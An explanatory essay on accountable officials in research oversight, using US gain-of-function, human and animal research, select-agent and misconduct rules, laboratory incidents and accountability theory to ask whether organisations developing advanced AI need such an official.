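# Designated accountable officials for the oversight of AI research

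## What does it mean for one official to answer for review decisions?

Institutions that do dangerous or regulated research often have to name a designated accountable official, a person who must explain and justify the institution's review decisions and who bears consequences if the institution made them improperly. The role is most familiar from laboratories that handle dangerous organisms and from research on human volunteers and animals. Institutions in those fields already have internal review committees, which examine proposed research and approve, change or reject it. They usually also have a governing board and outside auditors or government inspectors. Organisations that develop advanced AI now have to decide whether to name such an official too. It is not obvious what one more person adds to all those bodies, and that depends on what it means to answer for a decision that many people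 made.

### A virus project, from the laboratory to the funder

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to use federal funding to alter a gene in an animal virus, to find out why it infects one species and not a close relative. The altered virus might infect more species than the original. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways (a change in the range of hosts is one) and could seriously damage society. Research that only might have such a result, like the virologist's project, can go ahead after review.

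The researcher must first judge whether her own project fits the definitions and attest to that judgement in writing. Her project might fit, so she takes it to the university's review committee, which must have at least five members who know enough life science to follow the work and who have no conflict of interest. She and the committee do an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the application goes in. If the funding agency is interested, she and the committee do a full analysis and add a plan for reducing the risks. A designated contact at the university then certifies the application by signing a statement that it is accurate and truthful. The agency sends the assessment to an independent body outside the university, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The agency then decides whether to fund the project.

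(The virologist would have had to wait, in any case. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, such work stays paused until NIH sets its own requirements.)

The university will also have made broader promises, called assurances. An assurance is an institution's written promise to a government agency that it will follow stated rules. It covers a whole class of future work, whereas a certification confirms one thing on one date. The person who signs an assurance is the Institutional Official. West Virginia University's *Authorized Institutional Official*, a glossary entry, describes an officer with authority to speak for the institution and legally commit it to federal rules, including those on human participants, animals, biological agents and research misconduct.

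Now suppose the altered virus infects a technician, and an investigator asks who was responsible. She could be asking any of four things.

- **Who did the review?** The committee did, and then the outside body.
- **Who decided?** The agency decided to fund the project. But the virologist decided to propose it, and the committee settled on a plan that it thought good enough.
- **Who answers for the decision?** The designated contact vouched for the truth of the application, which is a narrower thing than the soundness of the committee's judgement. Among the roles that the policy sets out inside the university, none carries a distinct duty to defend that judgement afterwards.
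- **Who is legally liable?** If the virologist failed to recognise and report that her work had become dangerous, she and the university could both lose federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, with further penalties possible. That exposure comes from the failure to report. Approving a bad plan is a different fault.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish answerability, an obligation to justify and explain, from blameworthiness, and argue that someone can owe an explanation without being at fault. They write about people who set AI agents to work, but the distinction is general. Legal liability is a third concept, meaning exposure to a penalty that a court or agency can impose. A university can pay a fine without anyone there explaining the decision, and a government minister can explain a failure to parliament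 and resign over it without having broken any law.

### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that receives the account. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Jerry Mashaw (2005), in *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, reaches a similar view by asking what the dictionary's "liable to be called to account" leaves out, and he adds the standard by which the forum judges. Together, the two papers give five elements: who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard and with what consequence. Mashaw also asks through what process, which can go under "to whom" because a board can hardly act as a forum if it has no way to ask questions.

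An inquiry needs to identify who was responsible for a failure. *Designing Responsibility*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), criticizes the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding blaming individuals. The commission's report described management failures without naming who was responsible for them. It stated that information was not shared and analysis was not pooled, so a reader who wanted to fix the problem could not tell whose job to change.

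The question of whom an official answers to is easy to overlook because openness looks like a substitute for answering to someone. The outside body in the virus case has to publish an annual report on its recommendations. That is useful, but Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, an introduction to research on the subject, warns that even forums with large formal powers can be "paper tigers" if they are unwilling or unable to monitor anyone. An official may also face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The funder, the university president and the laboratory's neighbours may all demand an account and judge it by different criteria.

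The official has to answer for something specific. Thompson points out that it may be impossible to find any one person who caused "the environmental harm" from an oil spill, but that people can be identified who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling. In the virus case, "the infection" is too broad, while "approving the plan without asking how anyone would notice a sick technician" is about right.

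Without a *standard*, people judge by results, so a careful committee that was unlucky looks worse than a careless one that was lucky. The standard could be whether the committee followed its procedure, whether its estimate of the risk was reasonable given what it knew, or whether anybody got hurt. Mashaw observes that the same action can be acceptable within one accountability relationship and deficient within another. An official who does not know in advance which standard applies cannot prepare to meet it.

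Theorists have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of a penalty distinguishes being held to account from supplying information voluntarily. A penalty has to be possible but need not be imposed. Consequences can include a fine, dismissal, a ruined reputation, or the forum's veto of the decision. They can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament imposes the punishment.

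Under this definition, an official gives an account after the event, but expecting to give one can change what the official does beforehand. An official who expects hard questions in June may ask the committee the same questions in January. Accountability is also narrower than control because it requires someone to explain what happened. A dean who orders a laboratory to close controls it without anyone having to explain anything.

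### Four jobs that one title can cover

Titles like "responsible official" give little indication of the holder's duties. The holder may do one or more of at least four jobs.

| Job | What the holder does | In the virus case | What the holder may lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signing | Binds the institution to rules | The Institutional Official signs the university's assurance | Any knowledge of the project |
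| Deciding | Approves, changes or refuses work | The committee settles the risk plan; the agency decides on funding | Any view of what happens afterwards |
| Monitoring | Checks that the work keeps to its terms | The committee re-examines the risk plan at least once a year | The power to stop what it finds |
| Acting as contact | Carries information between institution and government | The designated contact must hear within 24 hours if the work may have become dangerous | A say in the decision |

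None of these jobs makes someone accountable by itself. Someone can sign for twenty years without having to justify a signature. A job becomes accountable when the five elements apply to it, and they apply differently to each job. A signatory can fairly answer for whether the institution kept its promise, but hardly for a technical judgement inside one project. A monitor can answer for what she missed. She can also answer for work that continued after she objected, but only if she had stop authority, the power to halt work at once without first getting a superior's agreement.

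Combining jobs reduces the number of posts but can weaken oversight, because someone who approves a plan and then monitors it is checking her own decision. Thompson describes a larger-scale case in which the US agency that regulated offshore drilling before the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in 2010 had to both encourage drilling and police its safety. There was plain corruption at the agency, but Thompson thinks the promotional work would probably have overshadowed the safety work even without it. The government later split the agency into three.

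### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this difficulty the problem of many hands. His later chapter, *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004), adds that philosophers had missed it because they pictured the official as a leader who gathers the facts and acts alone.

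A committee vote can make it seem that no member is responsible for the decision. Suppose all five members approve the virus project when three votes would have been enough. Each member can truthfully say that the project would have passed without her vote. But if that excuses one of them, it excuses all five, which leads to the absurd conclusion that nobody approved the project. Thompson's 2017 chapter answers this excuse with an amended test for a cause, borrowed from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. An action still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been sufficient to produce the outcome. Without the two surplus votes, each of the remaining three would have been necessary. Any member could have been among those three, so all five are causes of the approval.

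In the 1980 paper, Thompson asks of each person whether she helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects two common alternatives, which are to hold whoever is highest in the chain of authority responsible or to spread responsibility over the whole group. He is also strict about excuses. In the 2017 version, an executive who did not foresee a particular blunder is still at fault if she should have known that blunders of that kind were likely. He thinks people who say they had no choice usually had alternatives they disliked.

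This accounts for more of the responsibility than one might expect, but Thompson concedes that it cannot account for all of it. On the drilling rig, engineers got their managers' approval for riskier pipes than the company's standards allowed, supervisors ignored warnings about equipment, and the rig's operator skipped a procedure that might have revealed the flaws. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge. Everyone's share of the fault still adds up to less than the harm.

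The standard objection to naming one official in advance, that it may only produce someone to blame, has force. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to decide who answers: the organisation, the person at the top, any member, or each member according to her contribution. Naming an official comes closest to the second, in which one person answers for everybody. He notes that this arrangement often meets moral objections once the forum starts imposing penalties, because the penalty need not match what the person did. Thompson sees the opposite risk, that the person may "take responsibility" in public and suffer nothing. In the virus case, the university could dismiss an official who never had the power to refuse the project, or let her apologise and carry on, and the committee would work as before in either case.

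Thompson gets round this by changing what the named person answers for. He would designate overseers who answer for watching how the organisation works and for changing it, or recommending changes, when it is faulty. An official who let a member with a conflict of interest vote on the virus project, or who never read the annual reviews, would be answering for her own failure rather than other people's, whether or not the virus caused harm. He thinks it is not enough to add a line to an existing officer's job description, and he admits the irony of solving the problem of too many hands by adding more. His overseers also need to be both independent and knowledgeable. It is hard to be both, since overseers learn much of what they need to know from friendly colleagues inside the organisation.

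This seems a good but limited answer to the charge of scapegoating. It rests on three case studies that Thompson calls illustrative sketches, so it gives a reason to think that a named overseer *could* work. Whether the threat of personal penalties makes overseers more careful is a separate, empirical question. One of his cases also shows how easily an overseer can be left without the necessary power. The commission on the 2001 attacks proposed a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordinating the intelligence agencies, but the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

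## Who answers for regulated research in universities and laboratories?

The virologist's university already has several officials who help oversee her work, because the US regulates research according to the kind of harm it can do. Separate rules cover experiments on people, experiments on animals, genetically altered organisms, the most dangerous pathogens, and scientific fraud, and each set gives someone a different job. The Responsible Official for dangerous pathogens comes closest to being a fully accountable official, but even that person answers for whether the laboratory obeyed the rules, not for whether an experiment was worth its risk.

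### Research on people: officials can block but not approve

A university that wants federal money for research on human volunteers must hold an approved assurance before the work starts, according to guidance from OHRP, the office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that oversees such research. It must also certify to the funding agency that the institutional review board, the review committee named in the assurance, has approved the study.

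Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, senior officials may review a study that the committee has approved and then approve or reject it themselves, but they may not approve a study that the committee has not approved. *Review by institution*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), uses the same wording for research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration.

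University officials can overrule the committee only to stop research. For example, the vice-president for research can block an approved drug trial if she thinks the plan for treating injured volunteers is too thin. But neither she nor the university's president can approve a trial the committee has rejected, even one that would bring the medical school $20 million. The researchers can revise their plan and go back to the committee.

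The case for this one-way rule is that officials who answer for a university's income have a reason to approve lucrative work. If they could overrule a refusal, researchers would take every refusal to them. The drawback is that an overly cautious committee can hold up a useful study, and no official can overrule it. The rule treats a wrongly approved study as worse than a wrongly rejected one, which seems reasonable when the people at risk are volunteers who trusted the university.

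The rule gives less accountability than it might seem to. Further review by officials is optional, so a university complies even if its officials never conduct one. Officials who do conduct a review have no duty under this rule to give reasons. They can still influence the committee indirectly if the university lets them choose its members or set its budget.

Under the suspension section of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, the committee may stop a running study by suspending or ending its approval if researchers break the committee's conditions or volunteers suffer unexpected serious harm. It must promptly report its reasons to the researcher, university officials and the government. The official is told of the decision but does not have to make it.

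### Animal research: someone has to sign, and to be told

The rules for animal research make the senior official's role compulsory. NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015) requires the Institutional Official to sign the university's assurance. The Department of Agriculture's animal welfare regulations, in Title 9 of the federal code, use the same term for the person who can legally commit a research facility to meeting their requirements. The policy applies to research funded by the Public Health Service and covers all vertebrates, while the regulations also cover privately funded research but exclude most laboratory mice and rats.

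Both sets repeat the one-way rule and require regular reports to the Institutional Official. Every six months, the animal committee must review the whole programme, inspect the facilities and send the official a written report that separates minor deficiencies from significant ones and sets a date for correcting each. Members who disagree can have their views included. If the university misses a deadline and a significant deficiency remains, the Agriculture regulations give the committee 15 business days to report this to the government through the Institutional Official.

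The Institutional Official receives two reports a year, so not knowing about a problem such as failing ventilation is a poor excuse. Thompson's overseers are responsible for monitoring how an organisation works, and the reports give the official at least some of the information she needs to do that.

The committee still holds the power to suspend an experiment, and must vote to do so at a meeting with a quorum. The Institutional Official then reviews the reasons with the committee, takes corrective action and reports to the government. The official therefore corrects a failure that someone else has identified. A senior enough official could presumably get a laboratory closed sooner, but she would be using her rank in the university. Neither set of rules requires her to monitor experiments day to day.

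### Misconduct: one person investigates and another decides

If a colleague accuses the virologist of inventing her data, another official becomes involved. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) revised the federal rules on such cases. The lawyers Thaler, Abid and colleagues (2024) write in *ORI Unveils Final Rule on Research Misconduct* that this was the first change in nearly two decades, and that universities had until 1 January 2026 to start applying the new requirements.

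Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Deciding Official* (2024), the deciding official makes the final determination on an allegation and on how the university responds. The same person cannot also be the Research Integrity Officer, who administers the process, so the person who pursues a case does not judge it.

The deciding official must put the decision in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Decision by the Institutional Deciding Official* (2024) requires it to state whether the university found misconduct, who committed it, and what the university has done or will do in response. The decision goes into an official record. The National Law Review's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule Modernized and Streamlined Regulations* explains that this record also holds the investigation report and the complete record of any appeal. Someone reading the file years later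 can find out who made the decision and what evidence they had.

That is more than the human research rule guarantees when an official declines to block a study, but the listed contents do not include the official's reasons, so a reader may have to infer them from the investigation report. The deciding official also judges only whether someone cheated, after the fact, and has no say in whether honest research is too dangerous to do.

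### Biosafety: a committee, an officer and a gap above them

The virologist's altered virus also comes under the NIH Guidelines, which cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The guidelines apply mainly as a condition of NIH funding, and the duties fall on four parties.

The institution must set up a biosafety committee, ensure that the research follows the Guidelines and report significant problems to NIH within 30 days. The committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. It assesses the containment each project needs, approves or rejects the work and reviews it periodically.

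An institution must have a biological safety officer only if it works at either of the two highest of four containment levels, grows organisms in volumes of more than ten litres, or does research on organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population. NIH (2024) added the requirement for gene drives in an amendment that took effect in September of that year. The officer sits on the committee, inspects laboratories, gives technical advice, plans for spills and reports violations to the committee and the institution. Under Virginia Tech's policy, for instance, the committee reviews the results of the officer's periodic inspections.

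The lead researcher is responsible for full compliance "on behalf of the institution", according to an extract from the Guidelines in the University of South Carolina's *Principal Investigator Responsibilities*. She must get the committee's approval before starting any work that requires it.

Nobody in this arrangement has the Institutional Official's job. The University of Miami's *2014 IBC Self Assessment* (2014), a compliance checklist, records that the annual membership list sent to NIH must identify the committee's chair, a contact person and any biological safety officer. The contact person need not have any authority. The safety officer can find and report faults, but the Guidelines do not give her authority to stop work. If an institution breaks the Guidelines, NIH can suspend its funding or require it to get approval for each project in advance. These penalties affect the whole institution,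 including laboratories that did nothing wrong.

ABSA International (2026), the main professional association for biosafety staff, wrote to NIH in March asking it to define the duties an Institutional Official for biosafety would have and the responsibilities of the safety officer. It also asked NIH to give biosafety committees authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that oversee human and animal research. It opposes requiring safety officers to hold advanced degrees or credentials, because many people cannot get or afford the credentials until mid-career and small programmes may not need them.

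NIH may soon do some of this. On 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* (2026) gives the public until 19 October to comment. The draft would extend oversight beyond genetically altered material. CITI Program (2026), a provider of research compliance training, lists assurances, incident reporting and documentation among the draft's new requirements for institutions. Someone must sign an assurance, so biosafety would probably get an official similar to the Institutional Official in animal research. NIH planned to publish the final version in autumn 2026, according to the timeline in its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026).

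### The Responsible Official, clause by clause

US law restricts the possession, use and transfer of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. An institution generally needs a federal registration to hold them, and must name a Responsible Official to get one. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), the current text of the HHS regulations, defines this official as someone with "the authority and control to ensure compliance". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the select agent programme.

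The institution chooses the candidate, but the government must approve her after a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. Grounds for refusing or suspending a registration include suspected terrorism and acting as the agent of a foreign power. The assessment does not test competence, for which the clause requires only that the official be familiar with the regulations.

**Authority.** The official must have the authority and responsibility to act for the institution, and must ensure that it complies. The section does not explicitly give the official power to stop work. Someone who must ensure compliance ought to be able to halt work that breaks the rules, but whether they can in practice depends on the institution. A few powers are more definite. For example, where a laboratory holds the most dangerous agents, nobody can enter outside business hours without specific approval from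 the official or a designee.

The official must be physically present at the institution, because she has to be able to respond to incidents promptly. Telephone or video contact does not count, so a vice-president in another city would not qualify. For the same reason, a registration covers one physical location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings, where she can do the job.

The responsible official must ensure that someone inspects every registered space each year. The institution must correct any deficiencies and document both the inspection results and the corrections. The official must also review each procedure for killing select agents every year, and again whenever the procedure fails, the procedure changes or a new lead researcher takes over.

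**Reporting.** If a procedure for killing an agent fails, the official must investigate. She must tell the government immediately if she cannot find the cause or if the material has already gone to another location. She must also report select agents found in diagnostic samples, immediately if they are among the most serious, and tell the government why a worker has lost access. The registered individual or institution must immediately report a theft, loss or release. The rule does not name the official, though in practice she would be the obvious person to make that report.

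The official also has to give staff the contact details of two government hotlines where they can report safety or security concerns anonymously, without going through her.

**Alternates and departures.** The institution may name alternates, who need the same authority when they act for the Responsible Official. If it loses its Responsible Official, it must notify the government immediately, and it may keep or use select agents only if it appoints another approved person. But no clause in the section protects the official from dismissal, and the notice does not have to give a reason for the departure. The regulations are stricter on this point for laboratory workers. An institution with an approved alternate who is willing to go along with it could probably replace a troublesome official without much delay.

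The government can suspend an institution's registration, after which the institution must stop all use of the agents concerned. It can also fine individuals and institutions. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* sets the maximum fine at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, before adjustment for inflation. An institution can appeal a suspension within 30 days, and administrative judges can hear disputes over fines.

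This role meets the five elements of accountability fairly well. It has a named person, a forum that can inspect without warning, a written standard and a possible personal penalty. The fifth element, what the official answers for, is limited to compliance. For example, some experiments, such as giving a select agent resistance to a drug that doctors need, require approval from the HHS Secretary. The Responsible Official has to make sure that nobody does such an experiment without approval, but she does not have to defend the Secretary's decision to approve it.

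| Role | Who appoints | What the person can stop | Reports to | Sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official reviewing research on people | The institution, if it wants such a review | Any study that the committee has approved | The institution's leadership | HHS can withdraw funding from the institution |
| Institutional Official for animal research | The institution | Can refuse approval; formal suspension needs a committee vote | NIH and the Department of Agriculture | Loss of the assurance; fines on the facility |
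| Misconduct deciding official | The institution, separately from the integrity officer | No power over hazardous work; can order action on misconduct | HHS, through the written record | Federal action against the institution; no specific penalty for a poor decision |
| Biological safety officer | The institution, where the Guidelines require one | Nothing under the Guidelines alone | The biosafety committee and the institution | NIH can restrict the institution's funding |
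| Responsible Official | The institution, with federal approval | Work that breaks the rules, by implication | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | Fines on individuals or institutions; suspended registration |

### Five failures in laboratories that had an official

Five of the best-known failures since 2006 happened at four institutions, each required to have a Responsible Official. In two of the five, the main trouble was that people did not report a problem they knew about.

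In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after helping to clean a chamber used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*. She had no federal approval to work with the bacteria. Doctors diagnosed her that April, but the university did not tell the CDC until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a group that monitored biological weapons research, had asked for its records. The university had also failed to report blood tests that suggested three other workers had been exposed to the organism that causes Q fever.

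The Responsible Official did not need permission to call CDC. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined the case in 2007 and pointed to confusion over what counts as an exposure. That confusion hardly excuses a year's silence about a diagnosed infection, though it might excuse a delay over ambiguous blood tests. CDC suspended all the university's select agent work in June 2007, and the university paid $1 million the next year. The penalties therefore fell mostly on the institution, including researchers who had nothing to do with *Brucella*.

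CDC had a reporting failure of its own in 2014. Its influenza laboratory had sent a poultry laboratory a mild bird flu virus contaminated with the much more dangerous H5N1 strain. The poultry laboratory told CDC's influenza scientists about the contamination in May, but the agency's leaders did not find out until about six weeks later. A senior official with full authority may still be unable to act because the people who know about a problem have not told her.

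In CDC's other accident that summer, staff at one laboratory did not notice a mistake and sent anthrax bacteria they believed dead to less protected laboratories. Dozens of people may have been exposed, although nobody fell ill. In its own investigation in July, CDC emphasized the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. The Responsible Official could have objected to a bad plan, but no approved plan existed. The same month, CDC's director made a senior doctor the single point of accountability for laboratory safety across the agency, which suggests that he did not think the existing posts covered it. The head of the anthrax laboratory resigned soon afterwards.

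For more than a decade, Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, sent out live anthrax in samples it had supposedly killed with radiation. A commercial laboratory found live anthrax in one of these samples in May 2015, and the Defense Department eventually traced such material to nearly 200 laboratories. Its review found weaknesses in both the irradiation and the tests for surviving bacteria. A Responsible Official who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured, although she had the authority to question them.

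An Army investigation found no single person directly responsible, but it recommended holding 12 people accountable, including a former commander, for failures such as a poor response to earlier mishaps. This is much closer to Thompson's approach than to blaming whoever held the title. The government also changed the Responsible Official's job through amendments in January 2017, which introduced the present requirements for validating the procedures that kill select agents and investigating when those procedures fail. If those duties had existed earlier, someone might have asked why Dugway's tests kept coming back negative.

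In 2018, a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilised waste water at USAMRIID, the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, and the institute switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors found in 2019 that the institute was not maintaining adequate containment, with problems in both the new system and how staff followed procedures. The institute's managers knew the equipment had changed and had the authority to stop work until they were sure the new system worked, but CDC ordered the halt that July. The institute resumed some work in November and the rest in spring 2020, so the main penalty was months of lost research.

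These cases show that naming an official is not enough to prevent a serious failure, but they can't show how many failures such officials have prevented, because investigations start from something that went wrong. Every registered institution must have a Responsible Official, so there is also no comparison group of similar laboratories without one. Investigators also know in hindsight which of several hundred warnings mattered, which makes those warnings look more obvious than they were at the time.

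### What biosafety staff report about their authority

Surveys can include laboratories that have not had an accident, but they depend on what staff are willing to report. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) draws on several years of research, including a national survey sent to 1,096 biosafety contacts in spring 2024. Of these, 541 answered at least part of it. Of the 520 respondents in the US, 392 gave the number of biosafety or biosecurity practitioners at their institution. Eighty-seven reported one or none, and 137 reported five or more.

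Respondents with larger teams also reported more effective ways to raise compliance problems, such as anonymous hotlines. This fits the idea that oversight needs staff as well as a designated official. But the survey does not establish that hiring another safety officer reduces accidents. Institutions with larger teams were also more likely to do high-risk research, so they may differ in many other respects. About half of those who received the survey did not answer, and many respondents skipped questions.

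The evidence on authority is mostly testimony. Gillum and Vogel held a two-day meeting of biosafety professionals in March 2026 and name a dozen participants besides the organisers. Participants described staff who understood a laboratory's risks but lacked the authority to act on them, and who could lose influence or be seen as obstructive if they raised concerns. They said some staff therefore softened, delayed or withheld warnings. Gillum and Vogel recommend giving such staff clearer authority, including the power to halt work when nobody can manage its risks responsibly, and enough independence from competing pressures inside the institution.

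Anonymous comments that ABSA International collected in 2025 and 2026 include similar but blunter complaints. One safety officer objected that the same person can hand out grant money, recruit star researchers and oversee compliance. Another wanted an outside regulator to approve the restart of work after a major safety breach, so that managers could not overrule their own safety officer. The most-liked comment in the published selection, with 12 likes, was a call for biosafety committees to have the same leverage as the committees for human and animal research.

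Biosafety is a small profession, and the complaints from within it are not independent of one another. The 2024 survey recruited through ABSA, whose secretary took part in the March meeting. Biosafety staff also have an interest in more authority and money for biosafety. The testimony is therefore decent evidence that some safety officers feel unable to stop dangerous work, but poor evidence of how many actually are. Gillum and Vogel also report that some officers without formal authority still shape decisions because researchers trust them and seek them out. That influence depends on the people involved, so a new safety officer does not inherit it.

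## How did the contact for dual-use research become a certifying official?

The role of the contact who certifies the virologist's application grew out of an older one that did not include certification. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. A 2014 federal policy required universities that did the riskiest kinds with government money to name an Institutional Contact for Dual Use Research, who advised colleagues on the rules and dealt with the funding agency. In July 2026 the government replaced this role with an Institutional Contact for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research. The new contact must also certify funding applications, with possible legal penalties, but has no stated power to stop the research.

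### Three policies

The 2014 policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, so a contact could answer many questions by looking at the list. For example, a project that might make Ebola virus spread more easily needed review under the policy because Ebola was listed, but the same experiment on measles virus did not.

The 2024 policy lengthened the list and also covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, such as a virus that researchers had made more contagious. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy* (2024) gave institutions a year to prepare, until 6 May 2025. The president ordered a replacement that same month, when contacts had barely started on the larger job.

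The 2026 policy bases review on the potential consequences of the research rather than on a list of agents, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of scientific societies. Research on an obscure animal virus that nobody thought to list can now trigger a review, which seems right, but the contact can no longer check a list to find out whether a project needs one.

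| Policy | Research it covers | The contact's job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | Advises colleagues and deals with the funder |
| 2024 | A longer list, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The same |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, if the research could have one of seven results and seriously damage society | Certifies applications, and still advises and deals with the funder |

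### Two descriptions of one job

Under the section on roles in the U.S. Government policy of 2026, the contact certifies all applications for federal funding to ensure that they are "accurate and truthful", with compliance monitored "under penalty of law". The policy's definitions describe the contact as an "internal resource" for applying the policy and, where necessary, a liaison with the funding agency. This definition does not mention certification and would also have fit the contact's role in 2024.

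The roles of adviser and certifier can conflict. A researcher who is unsure about her project ought to tell an adviser, but she has less reason to tell a contact who must also sign for her application and may refuse after hearing her doubts. The contact has reason to be guarded too, because what she learns could later show that she knew the application was wrong. The combination can work, since many tax accountants both advise clients and sign their returns. But a contact can't drop the university's best-funded laboratory as easily as an accountant can drop a client.

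The number of applications is also a problem. Read literally, "all applications" would include those for history research. The policy presumably means only the life sciences, but a large medical school might still submit 1,200 of those applications a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take the contact 200 hours, or five working weeks, and ten minutes is too short to check whether a virologist has judged her own experiment correctly. In practice, the contact would have to rely on what the researcher and the review committee tell her.

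Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal briefing, tells universities to designate "a responsible institutional official". Despite the similar wording, the policy does not guarantee this contact the authority of the Responsible Official for select agents. Its conditions on committee members' expertise and conflicts of interest do not apply to the contact, and it sets no minimum rank for the role and no protection from dismissal.

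The contact's only evident power is to refuse to sign. That could be a strong power, since an application presumably can't go forward without a certification. But she can use it only before the money arrives, and only if something in the application is untrue. If the virologist accurately describes a reckless experiment, the contact has no stated ground for refusing. The policy also doesn't stop the university from appointing a more agreeable contact and trying again.

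### How a proposal moves through review

The virologist's written attestation depends on whether her altered virus has the potential to become dangerous. Under the policy, that potential exists if experts in the field would expect the result with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. She must consider informational risks as well as biological ones, including the chance that someone misuses her published method.

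If the answer is yes, she goes to the review committee, which the policy calls an institutional review entity. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and biosafety committee members on it. The review committee's initial analysis has to consider possible harm to society as well as to people in the laboratory.

The university then attests that someone has evaluated the proposal for the dangers the policy covers and that the researcher's answer is correct. It does this for every life sciences proposal, whether the researcher answered yes or no. One application therefore includes the researcher's judgement, the university's agreement with that judgement, and the contact's certification that the proposal is truthful. The policy does not specify who attests for the university, so the contact may sign twice.

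It is also unclear exactly when the contact signs. The policy ties certification to applications, which suggests that she signs before submission. No clause plainly requires her to certify the later, full assessment of risks and benefits, although federal reviewers rely on that assessment much more than on the initial analysis.

The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for risky projects that researchers have missed. The independent third-party review body must ensure that the project does not fall under the ban. A single body will serve all government agencies, with expertise ranging from microbiology and veterinary medicine to ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence agencies can give it information. Agency heads can request a review that takes no more than 30 days for a declared emergency or work critical to national security.

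The body is independent of the university, but its independence from the government is less clear. The funding agencies set it up, and government officials can sit on it, though members must have no conflicts of interest.

Once the project is funded, the committee oversees the plan for reducing risks and sends any changes to the agency for approval. The contact has no stated part in this monitoring. But if the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologist must halt it immediately and notify the contact, the committee and the agency within 24 hours. If the risk has grown but has not reached that point, the virologist should halt the work and notify the same people, with no stated deadline.

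The procedure is different if the virologist originally answered "no" and the outside body never saw her project. If the project begins to look potentially dangerous, she has to pause, analyse the risks with the committee and inform the agency. The policy does not tell her to inform the contact, even though the contact certified the original application, which has turned out to be wrong.

The duty to stop therefore falls on the researcher. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and calls this part radical because it puts responsibility squarely on the researcher. It makes sense to start with the researcher, who will usually be the first to see a surprising result. The arrangement is weakest when the researcher wants to carry on, and a contact with the authority to stop the work would be most useful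 then.

### What a false statement could cost

A false "no" would keep a project away from federal reviewers altogether, so the policy allows the third-party body to randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum, so a researcher who gives a false answer has at most about a one-in-four chance of being audited that year, and possibly no chance.

The policy penalizes both researchers and institutions. They can lose funding for up to five years for deliberately giving a false "no", failing to report dangerous work, or breaking the rules on oversight, tracking and reporting. A researcher's violation may also count as her employer's, so one dishonest virologist could in principle cost a whole medical school its grants. That should make a dean more willing to listen to a worried contact.

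None of these clauses specifies a personal penalty for the contact. The phrase "under penalty of law" presumably refers to general laws against lying to the federal government, but the policy does not identify them.

It does identify one law that could cost the university a great deal. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly gets federal money on false pretences. Private individuals who know of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. In 2019 the Justice Department announced that Duke University would pay $112.5 million to settle such a suit, which a former employee had brought over falsified data in grant applications and reports.

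A falsehood counts under this law only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. A university might argue that the agency would have funded the project anyway. To block this defence, the 2026 policy calls for a clause in each new contract or grant in which the recipient confirms that compliance with the policy is material to payment. The clause makes the defence harder, but a university could still use it, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government can't prove materiality merely by labelling a rule a condition of payment.

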